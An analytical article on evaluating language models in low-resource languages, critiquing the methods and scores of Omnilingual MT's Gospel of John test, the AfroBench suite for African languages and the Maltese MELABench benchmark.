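Memorisation may inflate one of Omnilingual MT's main results, that it roughly doubles the number of languages that systems can passably translate from. OMT-LLaMA reaches that level in 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200, Meta's earlier system for 200 languages. The figures come from translations of John into English, which were scored by an automatic metric. A curve fitted to human-graded BOUQuET translations converted the scores to a five-point human scale, and the researchers counted the languages that averaged at least 2.5. Memorised English verses help most with translation into English, and OMT-LLaMA started from Llama 3 while NLLB-200 didn't, so some of the gain may come from verses Llama 3 had already memorised.

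Human grading of BOUQuET translations suggests that much of the improvement is real. Across 57 pairings of source and target language, OMT-LLaMA averaged 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for the strongest competing system, and it was ahead in 44 of them. The gap was widest for translation from well-resourced into low-resource languages, where the averages were 2.99 and 1.61. But these pairings cover only 80 language varieties, and most languages in the Bible test have no human grading.

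A low score on John is more informative than a high one. A model that can't translate the text it was probably trained on most is unlikely to translate a news report in the same language well. The exception is a model that can process the language but doesn't recognise its name in the prompt. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check every rare language name with every competing model, and that better instructions or a few solved examples might have raised those models' scores.

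## AfroBench: one suite from 22 existing datasets

*AfroBench* covers 15 tasks across 64 African languages, whereas the Gospel of John test measures one skill in 1,561 language varieties. To build the suite, Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025) gathered 21 published datasets and made one more from the text of one of them. They then ran twelve language models on all 22.

AfroBench combines existing datasets partly because researchers overlook African test data. Megaverse, an earlier multilingual suite, tested African languages on only three tasks and left out the African part of Belebele, a reading test that covers 29 African languages. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues built a similar suite, Sahara, from public datasets.

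### What went into the suite

The language counts below include English, French, Portuguese or Arabic where a dataset has them.

| Tasks | Datasets | Languages in each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling words: parts of speech, names | MasakhaPOS, MasakhaNER-X | 20 | accuracy or F1 |
| Sorting texts: topic, sentiment, intent, hate speech, inference | SIB-200, MasakhaNEWS, AfriSenti, NollySenti, Injongo-Intent, AfriHate, AfriXNLI | 5 to 55 | accuracy or F1 |
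| Answering questions: on a passage, across languages, in school science, in exam subjects | Belebele, NaijaRC, AfriQA, Uhura, AfriMMLU, MMMLU | 3 to 31 | accuracy or F1 |
| School maths | AfriMGSM | 18 | exact match |
| Translation | FLORES-200, MAFAND, NTREX, SALT | 7 to 58 | chrF |
| Summarising news | XL-Sum | 12 | BERTScore |
| Restoring accents | AfriADR | 5 | chrF |

BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of a summary with those of a reference, so that a near-synonym earns some credit.

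The suite is a list of datasets with shared prompts and scoring code, and the owners host the datasets themselves. Masakhane's *AfroBench* collection on Hugging Face links to 21 datasets from six accounts and omits AfriHate. Owners can change their datasets at any time, so a later run may not use exactly the same files as the AfroBench paper. For example, Masakhane last updated MasakhaNEWS in December 2025, about four months after the paper appeared.

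AfroBench has about 385,000 test items, and the researchers ran most of them with several prompts. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost about $2,500 each to run, and a hosting service for open models cost another $1,200. To make later runs cheaper, Ojo and colleagues also defined AfroBench-Lite, which has one dataset for each of seven tasks, in English and 14 African languages.

Coverage of the 64 languages is uneven. Yorùbá appears in 21 datasets, Hausa and Igbo in 19 and Swahili in 18. Thirteen languages appear in ten or more, while 60% appear in fewer than five. Kamba, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers, appears in two, the topic test SIB-200 and the translation test FLORES-200, which both use the same small set of translated web text.

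Belebele's passages also come from FLORES-200, so three of the seven Lite datasets share a source. A bad translation in FLORES-200 can lower a model's score on all three tasks. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that translation scores for Yorùbá were nearly as low as those for Wolof, although far more Yorùbá text is available. The report attributes this to known faults in the Yorùbá part of FLORES, which other researchers have also found in datasets derived from it.

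### Stripping accents to make a test

AfriADR is the only new dataset. Ojo and colleagues chose the five MAFAND languages that use diacritics most heavily: Ghomálá', Fon, Igbo, Wolof and Yorùbá. They removed every accent and tone mark from the sentences and asked the models to restore them, with the original sentence as the correct answer. The Wolof sentence *Ñaari tàggatkat lañu yu xarañ lu kawe*, for example, becomes *Naari taggatkat lanu yu xaran lu kawe*. This produced 7,567 test items without any new annotation.

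Restoring the marks is useful because people often type these languages without them, and they distinguish many words in Yorùbá. But the reference answers come from the MAFAND translations, so if a translator left out a mark, a model that correctly restores it loses points. The translation task uses the same sentences, so if they were in a model's pretraining data, the answers to both tasks were too.

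A model can earn a substantial score on this task by returning its input unchanged. Only four of the 31 letters in the Wolof sentence carry marks, so the stripped version still shares most of its short character sequences with the original and would score about 60 by the chrF formula. GPT-4o, the best model on the whole suite, averaged 54.9 over the five languages, and a small model fine-tuned for the task averaged 79.4. These averages aren't directly comparable with the 60, because copying would score lower in languages with denser marking. Reporting the score of the unchanged input for each language would show how much of a model's score comes from restoring accents.

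### Five templates and one reported score

Ojo and colleagues treat every task as text generation from a prompt. But for classification and multiple-choice questions, they compare the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of reading the answer from free text. They report using the same method for models available to them only through a company's API. Such APIs usually provide few of these probabilities, so it's unclear how they applied the method to these models.

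AfroBench uses five prompt templates for most tasks, all with English instructions. It uses about three for text generation tasks, because long outputs are expensive and the wording had less effect. The five templates for natural language inference differ considerably. One gives the premise and asks whether the hypothesis is "True, False, or Neither". Another names the language and asks for exactly "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The true-or-false version worked best for seven of the twelve models, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the one that names the language. The published scores for natural language inference therefore come from different prompts for different models.

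Ojo and colleagues report only the score from each model's best template, so that sensitivity to wording does not put any model at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable aim, but the method biases the scores upward because they chose the best template using the test items.

With five equally good templates, luck could add about four points to the best score on the 204 Wolof sentences. On 500 items at the same 60% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points and the gain is 2.5, because the largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the mean. When the templates share their items, their errors are correlated, and if the correlation between any two is r, the gain becomes

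expected gain = 1.16 × standard error × √(1 − r).

The gain is 1.8 points if r is 0.5 and 1.1 points if r is 0.8.

The bias in AfroBench is probably smaller still, because Ojo and colleagues chose one template per model for each whole dataset, not for each language. AfriXNLI, the inference test, has the same 600 items in each of 16 languages, so the bias there could be as high as 2.3 points. If all 9,600 items were independent, the standard error would be 0.5 points and the bias at most 0.6. The risk is greatest for small datasets such as NaijaRC, with 357 questions in total, where the bias could reach 3 points.

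Chance can't explain the differences Ojo and colleagues found between templates. On hate speech, GPT-4o scored 63.5 with its best template and 49.5 on average over all five. On questions in an African language about an English or French passage, its best score was 43.4 and its average was 31.6. The wording made little difference to translation into African languages, where the figures were 35.1 and 34.4. The next table averages the published task scores. It leaves out summarization because the paper reports no average over templates for that task.

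| Model | Best template | Average template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 55.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.9 | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.5 | 43.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.3 | 36.9 | 4.4 |

Reporting the best template's result instead of the average raises every model's score by 3 to 4.5 points and doesn't change the order of these five. The figures are approximate. GPT-4o's published average for reading comprehension (71.4) is higher than its published best (69.2), so the two sets of results can't cover exactly the same data.

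The average over templates would show what performance a user could expect from a reasonable prompt, but it would penalise models for the researchers' mistakes. One of the five templates for MasakhaNEWS lists "geography" among the possible topics and omits "business", one of the dataset's real labels, so a model that follows that template exactly will get every business story wrong.

Choosing the template on a development set would keep luck out of the test score and would rarely select a faulty template. Most of the fifteen tasks had training data for a baseline, and a few hundred of those examples would have been enough for a development set. Beyene and colleagues took the templates for *mSTEB* from AfroBench's list of winners, which Ojo and colleagues had chosen partly on the same SIB-200 test sentences that *mSTEB* uses, including the Wolof ones. The choice pooled 55 languages, so it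 can hardly have inflated the Wolof score by much, but *mSTEB*'s prompts weren't fully independent of its test items.

### Prompted models against small trained ones

Across the whole suite, GPT-4o averaged 59.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.5. The best open model, Gemma 2 27B, averaged 47.7. GPT-4o's lead over Gemma was widest on intent classification (41 points), followed by school science (29) and maths (23).

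Ojo and colleagues could compare the prompted models with specialised ones on eleven of the tasks. The specialised models were mostly small multilingual models fine-tuned on the task's training data, with NLLB-200 used for translation. They averaged 70.4, which was 11.5 points above the best prompted model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 58.9. The task scores in their table give a slightly wider gap of about 13 points for both Gemini and GPT-4o.

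Almost half of this gap comes from two tasks, tagging parts of speech and finding names. The fine-tuned model scored 89.4 and 84.6 on them, and GPT-4o scored 62.8 and 40.7. Without these two tasks, the gap between GPT-4o and the specialised models falls to 8.6 points. Both tasks require a prompted model to return a list in an exact format, such as a word and its tag in brackets for every word in the sentence, so some of its errors may be format errors. But format probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B beat prompted models, including GPT-5.2, in the tagging and parsing tests of *AfriSUD* (2026). On topic classification and inference, the best prompted models were already two or three points ahead of the fine-tuned ones in AfroBench.

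The choice of templates favoured the prompted models, because fine-tuned models have no template to choose. Leakage between training and test data would have favoured the fine-tuned models, and Ojo and colleagues didn't check the 22 datasets for it. Leakage probably can't explain a gap of 20 points or more on a single task, but it could explain a gap of three points.

### English and African languages

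AfroBench-Lite allows a comparison with English on the same seven tasks. The first four models below were in the original comparison, and Ojo and colleagues added the others in 2025.

| Model | English | 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
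| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4 | 49.7 | 11.7 |

Gemma 2 27B was less than five points behind GPT-4o in English and more than 22 behind in African languages. A developer who compared them only in English would have thought them nearly equal. The English and African translation scores aren't quite comparable, because the African score measures translation out of English or French, while the English score must come from translation into English.

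The 2025 models' narrower gaps between English and African languages are partly misleading. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the African average rose by one point, while the English average fell by four. GPT-4.1 scored 73.9 on English reading comprehension, against 93.4 for the much smaller Gemma 2 27B, but it seems very unlikely that GPT-4.1 reads English so much worse. Llama 4 Maverick scored 97.6 on English maths problems but exactly 25.0 on reading comprehension, the score expected from guessing among four options. On English exam questions it scored 11.2, less than half the guessing rate. Most plausibly, the evaluation software misread or rejected many of its answers.

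If the same fault affected the African scores, the ranking of models is unreliable too. Gemma 3 27B leads Llama 4 Maverick by 52.6 to 49.7 in the overall African average, but trails it by 52.2 to 61.6 on the five tasks other than reading comprehension and exam questions.

### Web text and scores

Among the 14 African languages of AfroBench-Lite, Swahili had the highest scores and Wolof the lowest. Swahili also had the most text in MADLAD-400, a multilingual collection of web text, with about 2.4 gigabytes, and Wolof had the least, with about 5 megabytes. Azime and colleagues compared GPT-4o's score in each language with the amount of text in that language in *FineWeb2*. The rank correlation was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

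These correlations are imprecise because they cover only 14 languages, with rough 95% ranges of 0.6 to 0.95 for topics and 0.15 to 0.9 for translation. There are also clear exceptions, such as Amharic, which has a good deal of text and does well on topics but badly on translation. Azime and colleagues think this may be because models split its script into units poorly. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how much text in each language it used to train GPT-4o, so the public collections are only a proxy for its training data.

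A correlation can't show that more text causes better scores, since languages with more text also tend to have more speakers, standard spelling and better translations in the test itself. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AfriqueLLM*, because they added text and measured the effect. They continued pretraining open models on text in 20 African languages, mixed with computer code, mathematics, machine-translated documents and some text in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. One was Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

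| Training of Qwen 3.5 4B | Score in the first 20 languages | Score in the newly added languages |
|---|---|---|
| none added | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| text in 20 African languages | 57.1 | 32.0 |
| the same, with more code and mathematics | 58.3 | 32.0 |
| the same, with text in 30 more African languages | 58.3 | 48.6 |

The last column covers Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, the five added languages with Lite datasets. Training on 20 other African languages did not improve their scores, even though the 20 included Swahili, a Bantu language like Lingala and Luganda. When the training included text in the five languages, their average rose by almost 17 points. Two older Qwen models gained a few points in languages that their training left out, so some cross-lingual transfer is possible. But that gain was much smaller than the gain from training on text in the language itself.

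### Solved examples

Ojo and colleagues also gave three models five solved examples with each item, or eight for the maths problems. GPT-4o's average rose from 57.1 to 58.8. The average fell for Gemma 2 27B, from 46.8 to 45.2, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 56.2 to 49.9.

GPT-4o gained most from examples where the instructions alone leave the task unclear. Its score for restoring accents rose by 7.8 points, and by 16.4 in Ghomálá', a language with hardly any text online. The prompt doesn't explain where the accents go in Ghomálá', but the examples show it. On hate speech, GPT-4o gained 5.8 points. The prompt defines both "hate" and "abuse", but even native speakers find them hard to tell apart, and the examples show how the annotators separated them. Gemini, for example, labelled a Yorùbá tweet insulting all Igbo people as abuse, but changed the label to hate when given examples.

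GPT-4o gained 4.9 points on maths when given examples. In one Yorùbá problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five don't grow. Without examples, GPT-4o answered that he has 30 flowers. After eight worked solutions in Yorùbá, it wrote out the steps and reached the correct answer, 25.

With five solved examples in the prompt, Gemini's reading comprehension score fell from 53.0 to 24.4, with four options per question, and its inference score fell from 62.0 to 35.9, with three labels. Both lower scores are close to chance. Five examples are very unlikely to remove a model's ability to read, so they more likely changed the form of its answers in a way that the scoring didn't handle. The same may be true of Gemma, whose score for finding names fell from 50.8 to 14.5 while its intent classification score rose from 35.2 to 56.7. The average effect of few-shot prompting therefore depends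 heavily on a few tasks where something probably went wrong.

### The leaderboard in 2026

AfroBench has a public leaderboard, and Ojo and colleagues planned to keep adding models. Azime and colleagues still used its 2025 scores in their 2026 report, with GPT-4.1 first at 67.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash second at 66.5. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) repeated the 2025 findings without adding any models, for Lelapa AI, a South African company that helped build the suite. Several generations of closed models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do in African languages.

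One reason may be money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the project's computing came from Google Cloud and OpenAI credits that expire. The Lite version costs less to run, but someone still has to pay to evaluate each new model. Google and OpenAI also make models on the leaderboard.

New results in 2026 come mainly from open models. Without continued pretraining on African languages, Qwen 3.5 4B averaged 46.0 in the 20 languages that Yu and colleagues trained on, against 31.5 for its predecessor of the same size. Their continued pretraining raised Qwen 3 14B from 40.3 to 63.6, above the 60.7 scored by Gemma 3 27B, a model almost twice as large.

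These figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's. Gemma 3 27B scored 52.6 on the leaderboard, eight points lower than in Yu and colleagues' table. Yu and colleagues tested only languages covered by their training, gave solved examples with every item and measured translation differently. They may also have tested a version of Gemma without instruction training. The adapted Qwen's 63.6 therefore doesn't show that this 14-billion-parameter open model has nearly caught up with GPT-4.1, which scored 67.0.

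### From chrF to SSA-COMET

Yu and colleagues kept the seven Lite datasets but replaced chrF as the translation score. chrF gives too much credit to near misses, such as *kitabu* for *vitabu*, and too little to correct translations worded differently from the reference. Ojo and colleagues acknowledged that such metrics sometimes agree poorly with human judgments. They had considered trained metrics, including AfriCOMET, which was built for African languages, but these didn't cover many of the 64 languages.

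SSA-COMET is a newer metric for African languages, a model trained to predict the quality of a translation. Yu and colleagues chose it because recent studies found that it agrees with human judgments significantly better than chrF does. The choice of metric affects how large the differences look. Gemma 3 27B scores 33.1 for translation in chrF on the leaderboard and 48.4 in SSA-COMET in their table, and the two scores can't be converted into each other.

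Like xCOMET in the Gospel of John test, a trained metric may be unreliable for languages that were rare in its training data, which are the languages that most need a better metric. Yu and colleagues also used SSA-COMET to filter parallel text for training, keeping 4 million of about a billion sentence pairs. A model trained on pairs selected this way may learn to produce whatever scores well on SSA-COMET. The team left this text out of the training data for their final models because it didn't help the larger Gemma, so their main results avoid the problem. For translating whole documents, they went back to a version of chrF.

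### What the average averages

The headline average adds up accuracy, F1, exact match, chrF and BERTScore as if a point meant the same in each. A model that guesses gets 33% on inference, 25% on four-option questions and 2.5% on intent classification, which has 40 labels. Correcting for chance on the Lite tasks, and leaving maths and translation as they are, changes the comparison with English:

| Average on AfroBench-Lite | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African | Gemma 2 27B, English | Gemma 2 27B, African |
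|---|---|---|---|---|
| as published | 85.1 | 66.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| corrected for chance | 82.7 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 33.3 |

Correcting for guessing widens the gap between English and African languages from 19 to 23 points for GPT-4o and from 37 to 43 for Gemma. Guessing inflates low scores more than high ones, so the uncorrected average understates the difference between weak and strong models.

BERTScore has no obvious guessing rate, but the prompted models' scores on summaries fell in a narrow range, from 44 to 68. Llama 2 7B scored 46.9 on summaries and 1.5 on intent detection, where scores ranged from 0.8 to 74.3. Tasks with a wide spread of scores have the most influence on the ranking, regardless of their importance to speakers. GPT-4o leads Gemma 2 27B by 41 points on intent detection, which accounts for over a fifth of its lead on the full suite.

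The full average also combines tasks that cover different languages. Ojo and colleagues average 16 scores, counting translation into and out of African languages separately. If each dataset within a task, and each language within a dataset, has equal weight, a 40-point gain in restoring accents in Fon raises the headline average by 0.5 points, because Fon is one of five languages in that task. A 40-point gain in translation into Kamba on FLORES-200 raises it by about 0.01 points, because Kamba is one of 57 languages in one of four translation datasets.

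AfroBench-Lite reduces this problem by using the same 14 languages for its tasks, but it leaves out the other 50, including Kamba. A developer choosing a model for Kamba speakers would learn almost nothing from either average. The two Kamba scores in the full suite are more useful, although they come from 204 sentences for topic classification and 1,012 for translation, all translated from English web articles.

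## MELABench: prompts, scoring and small trained models in Maltese

A single-language benchmark avoids averaging across languages, which can hide poor results in some of them. Maltese, the national language of Malta and an official language of the European Union, is a Semitic language written in the Latin script, with many words borrowed from Italian and English. For *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) surveyed the public Maltese datasets and assembled eleven of them into a benchmark. They ran 55 open models on it and compared them with small models that they fine-tuned for single tasks.

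### Eleven tasks from public data

The earlier Maltese benchmark had four tasks, three of which involved labelling words or sentence structure (Borg, 2025, *Language Data and Language Technologies Research in Malta*). MELABench keeps only the fourth, sentiment analysis, and adds ten others. This choice probably favours prompting, since prompted models did especially badly at labelling words in AfroBench.

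| Task | Text | Test items | Best prompted model, no example | Best prompted model, one example | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | online comments | 433 (probably 171) | 78.5 | 86.5 | 83.0 |
| Topic (SIB-200) | translated web articles | 204 | 60.9 | 74.3 | 84.9 |
| Topic (Taxi1500) | Bible verses | 111 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 77.5 |
| News categories | Maltese news | 2,297 | 36.1 | 25.9 | 58.3 |
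| Subjects (MultiEURLEX) | EU laws | 5,000 | 18.5 | 16.4 | 67.1 |
| Reading (Belebele) | translated web articles | 900 | 83.9 | not run | none |
| Translation from English (OPUS-100) | mixed public texts | 2,000 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Translation from English (FLORES-200) | web articles | 1,012 | 52.3 | 68.7 | none |
| Facts into sentences (WebNLG) | lists of facts | 1,778 | 36.0 | 41.2 | 31.6 |
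| Summaries (EUR-Lex-Sum) | EU laws | 188 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 42.5 |
| Headlines | Maltese news | 3,811 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |

The first five scores are macro-F1, Belebele's is accuracy, and the next three are chrF. The last two are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. The fine-tuned model is BERTu for the first five tasks and mT5-Small for the rest.

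Most of the text comes from EU documents, news and Wikimedia sites, with one task from the Bible, so the suite barely tests casual Maltese. Only the sentiment task uses social media posts, and the size of its test set is uncertain. Micallef and Borg list 433 test sentences. But Chaudhary, Micallef and Borg (2024), in *Topic Classification and Headline Generation for Maltese using a Public News Corpus*, count 851 sentences in the whole dataset, which leaves only 171 for testing after 595 for training and 85 for development. Micallef, Habash and Borg (2025) also give 171 in *Data Augmentation for Maltese NLP using Transliterated and Machine Translated Arabic Data*. The 433 is probably a copying error, because the sentence-parsing task in Borg's slides also has 433 test sentences. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 points with 171 sentences, compared with 1.9 with 433.

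The two news tasks took little work to make because nobody had to annotate individual articles. Chaudhary and colleagues took 25,403 articles from eight Maltese news portals and used the titles as reference headlines. For the categories, two native speakers merged the portals' 233 tags into broader ones, and further filtering left 17 categories and 15,374 articles. The quality of the category labels therefore depends on the portals' tagging, and headlines written to attract readers are poor references for summaries.

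### Likelihoods and generated answers

Micallef and Borg score the first six tasks by likelihood, so the model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability. For the other five, the model writes text and the software compares it with a reference.

The two methods can give different results for the same model on the same item. Suppose a Maltese comment praises a bus driver and the prompt ends with "Is the sentiment positive or negative?" The figures below are invented.

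| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" as the answer | 3% | 4% |
| Probability of "negative" as the answer | 2% | 6% |
| What the model writes if left to answer | "The writer took the bus to Valletta." | "It is a positive comment." |
| Scored by likelihood | right | wrong |
| Scored on the generated answer | wrong | right |

Likelihood scoring gives Model A credit for slightly preferring one of two answers, even though it would almost never generate either. Model B interprets the comment correctly, but a general bias towards the word "negative" determines its likelihood score. Labels of different lengths cause a similar problem. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "science/technology" may score lower than "health" because it has more tokens.

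Such leanings can be strong. In the published results for the sentiment task without an example, at least ten models scored exactly 26.0, almost certainly because each gave the same answer to every comment. If 35% of the comments have one label and a model always gives that label, its F1 is 0.52 for that label and 0 for the other, for an average of 0.26. One of these models, Gemma 2 9B, answered 74.6% of the Maltese reading questions correctly, so its sentiment score evidently reflects a preference for one word rather than an inability to read Maltese.

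Scoring generated text has a different problem. Fourteen models got a chrF of 0.0 on FLORES-200 when the prompt had no solved example. Even a wrong answer in English would share some letters with the Maltese reference, so a score of zero suggests that the software received empty outputs. One possible cause is that the template ends with a colon, after which a model may begin its answer on a new line and the software may stop reading at the first line break. With one solved example, the same models scored between 16 and 69, apart from Gemma 2 9B, which has no one-example results. EuroLLM Instruct 9B, a model built for European languages, went from 0.0 to 68.7, the best result of any open model on that test.

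Micallef and Borg conclude that writing Maltese is much harder for the models than understanding it. That may well be true, but the zeros exaggerate the difference. Likelihood scoring always produces an answer, so even guessing earns some points, whereas a capable model can score zero on generated text because of a formatting fault.

### When the software knows how many labels to pick

In the news and EU-law classification tasks, an item can have several labels. The software ranks all the labels by likelihood and takes as many from the top as the answer key lists for that item.

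Suppose the portal tagged an article "Politics" and "EU", and the model ranks "Politics" first, "EU" second and "Economy" third. The software takes the top two labels because the answer key has two, so the F1 for this article is 1. A newspaper using the model to tag new articles would have no answer key. If it always took one label, it would miss "EU" and the F1 would be 0.67. If it always took three, it would add "Economy" and the F1 would be 0.80.

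The prompted models' scores on these two tasks are therefore higher than they would be in practice. Even so, the best prompted model reached 36.1 on the news categories and 18.5 on the EU laws, far behind BERTu's 58.3 and 67.1. A fairer method would use the development set to choose a cut-off, such as accepting every label above a certain probability, and apply it to the test items.

### What one example changes

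Micallef and Borg repeated the tests with one solved example in the prompt, usually taken from the training data. Scores improved on average for translation, headline writing and the other writing tasks, but results on the classification tasks were mixed.

The sentiment scores changed most. Llama 3 8B went from 26.0 to 80.6 and Salamandra 7B from 27.0 to 79.3. A single example comment can't teach a model to understand Maltese, so it must have shown the models what an answer looks like. But on the Bible verses, 35 models scored exactly 6.3. With six topics, a model gets that score if it gives all 111 verses the same topic and is right about 26 of them. These models most likely repeated the topic of the example.

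Some models did worse when the prompt included an example because of how they had been trained. Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses, which teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. mT0's instruction tuning used requests without examples, and its largest version's score on sentiment fell from 78.5 to 61.1 when the prompt included one.

A zero-shot score alone would thus have put Llama 3 8B among the worst models for Maltese sentiment, and a one-shot score alone would not have shown mT0's strength. MELABench reports both scores but uses only one template per task, whereas AfroBench chose the best of several.

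### Exposure to Maltese

Micallef and Borg's main finding is that exposure to Maltese during training matters more than anything else they examined. They grouped the models by whether Maltese was part of pretraining, instruction tuning or neither, and excluded models whose developers don't disclose this. The averages below come from their published scores for individual models.

| Model | Maltese in training | Models | FLORES-200 chrF, no example | FLORES-200 chrF, one example | SIB-200 macro-F1, one example |
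|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | none | 13 | 3.1 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| Pretrained only | pretraining | 10 | 10.0 | 25.4 | 22.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | none | 8 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 25.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | pretraining | 8 | 23.4 | 24.9 | 38.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | instruction tuning | 3 | 34.5 | 59.0 | 51.2 |

Models with Maltese in their instruction tuning did best, by a wide margin on translation. But only three models were in that group, Aya-101 and two sizes of EuroLLM Instruct. Aya-101's instruction tuning in Maltese was mostly translation, so part of its advantage on the translation tests may come from practice at that task. The groups also differ in other ways, such as model quality and age.

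Larger models scored higher overall, but many of the largest were also trained on Maltese. When Micallef and Borg removed every model known to have been trained on Maltese, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. They recorded only whether a model had been trained on Maltese, not how much Maltese text was in its training data, which probably matters too.

Some models may also have seen the test items, since all eleven datasets are public and developers sometimes deliberately use public datasets for instruction tuning. Micallef and Borg acknowledge this but don't try to correct for it.

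### Instructions in English or in Maltese

The main experiments use English instructions with Maltese text. For comparison, Micallef and Borg translated the templates into Maltese with Google Translate, corrected them with a native speaker and reran the experiments. Results with the Maltese instructions were mixed but generally worse, especially for classification.

The models with Maltese in their instruction tuning were among those whose scores fell most when the prompts were in Maltese instead of English. Their developers had tuned them on Maltese texts with instructions written in English. Maltese speakers therefore have to write to these models in English to get the best results, which Micallef and Borg regard as a failure of usability.

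ChatGPT 4o, a stronger model, was less sensitive to the language of the instructions. In a side experiment with 100 items per task, it translated FLORES-200 sentences with a chrF of 74.4 from English instructions and 72.4 from Maltese ones. On OPUS-100, the scores were 69.7 and 64.0. With one example in the prompt, it scored 74.5 on FLORES-200 with either instruction language, and the difference on OPUS-100 fell to under two points.

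In Arabov and Khaybullina's Bashkir experiments, too, the prompted model did better with English instructions than with Bashkir ones. A translated instruction can be worse than the original because the model understands the language less well or because the translation is clumsy. Comparing one English template with one translation can't separate these causes, so neither study shows that English instructions are better in principle. Several independently written Maltese templates would help, since a fault in one would show up as a difference among the Maltese scores.

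Other evaluations put everything in the target language because people will use the models that way. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, for instance, label the answer options with Arabic letters in *HELM Arabic*, a public leaderboard. Such a test measures what a speaker would experience, including how well the model understands the instruction. English instructions give a better estimate of how well the model handles the text itself. A benchmark needs both kinds of test to support claims about usefulness to people who don't know English.

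### Words slotted into a translated template

In many languages, the words around the gap in a template have to agree with the word that fills it. In Maltese, the article *il-* changes before certain consonants, so "the oil" is *iż-żejt* instead of *il-żejt*. The article also merges with prepositions, so *fi* ("in") and *il-* become *fil-* ("in the").

MELABench's Maltese translation template contains *huwa bl-{source_language}* ("is in {source_language}"). This is correct in MELABench because both translation tasks go from English into Maltese, and "in English" is *bl-Ingliż*. Other source languages can need a different form, such as *bit-Taljan* for Italian. "In Maltese" is *bil-Malti*, which three of the suite's other templates use, so reusing the translation template to translate from Maltese would put a grammatical mistake into every prompt.

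The safest remedy is to write the full sentence for each language pair. Where there are too many pairs, the language name can stand alone after a colon, as in "Source language:", so that no other word has to agree with it. Nobody seems to have measured how much agreement mistakes lower scores. The effect may be small for a large model, but the mistakes occur only in the translated templates, so they would bias any comparison with English instructions.

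Templates also contain simpler mistakes. The Maltese reading template has the English word "Choices" above the answer options. The English template for Bible verses reads "The topic of the verse is", then the verse, and then a second "is". A bug in HELM Arabic dropped the passage from some questions that needed it. Mai and colleagues published a correction in June 2026 and report that some scores changed slightly. Reading a few completed prompts in each language would catch all of these mistakes.

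Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) faced a stricter version of the problem in *Language Equality has a Price*. They test models in 30 languages by having them play dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words. The prompt specifies the form of each move, and a program checks the move against a pattern. If the translated prompt asks for one keyword and the translated pattern expects another, a model loses even if it plays correctly. They had one language model translate prompts and patterns together in a single pass, and a model from another company check that they still matched. Native speakers then inspected six of the languages, not including Maltese, and most of their changes were to keywords and punctuation.

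### The case for small trained models

BERTu, the strongest baseline, has 126 million parameters, about a hundredth of Aya-101's 13 billion. Micallef, Gatt and colleagues pretrained it from scratch on Korpus Malti, a corpus of 466.6 million Maltese tokens (*Pre-training Data Quality and Quantity for a Low-Resource Language*, 2022). It can't write text, but with a small classification layer added, it can learn to classify texts from labelled examples. In MELABench it beat the best model prompted without examples on all five classification tasks, by 4.5 points on sentiment and by about 49 on EU laws.

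For tasks that need written output, Micallef and Borg fine-tuned mT5-Small, a multilingual model with 300 million parameters. It was far ahead on summaries of EU laws, with 42.5 against 7.7. Many prompted models scored 0.0 there, partly because the software cut off documents that were too long for them.

Micallef and Borg write that the prompted models did worse than the baselines everywhere except on sentiment, but their tables contain further exceptions. With no examples in the prompt, Aya-101 scored 36.0 on turning facts into sentences, against 31.6 for mT5-Small, which had poor, machine-translated data to learn from. Headline generation was practically a tie. On sentiment, Aya-101 and Gemma 2 Instruct 9B reached 86.5 and 85.0 with one example, against BERTu's 83.0, but the test set has 171 items, so either lead could be due to chance.

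BERTu also has an advantage that the results tables don't show, because its pretraining corpus, Korpus Malti, includes the test articles from the two news tasks. Chaudhary and colleagues note that the pretraining data left out the articles' tags and did not keep their sentences in order. Over half of the corpus is text from EU institutions, which probably includes many of the laws in the EU-law task. It is unclear how much this overlap helps, but BERTu's lead was also wide on SIB-200, whose sentences are translations of English web articles.

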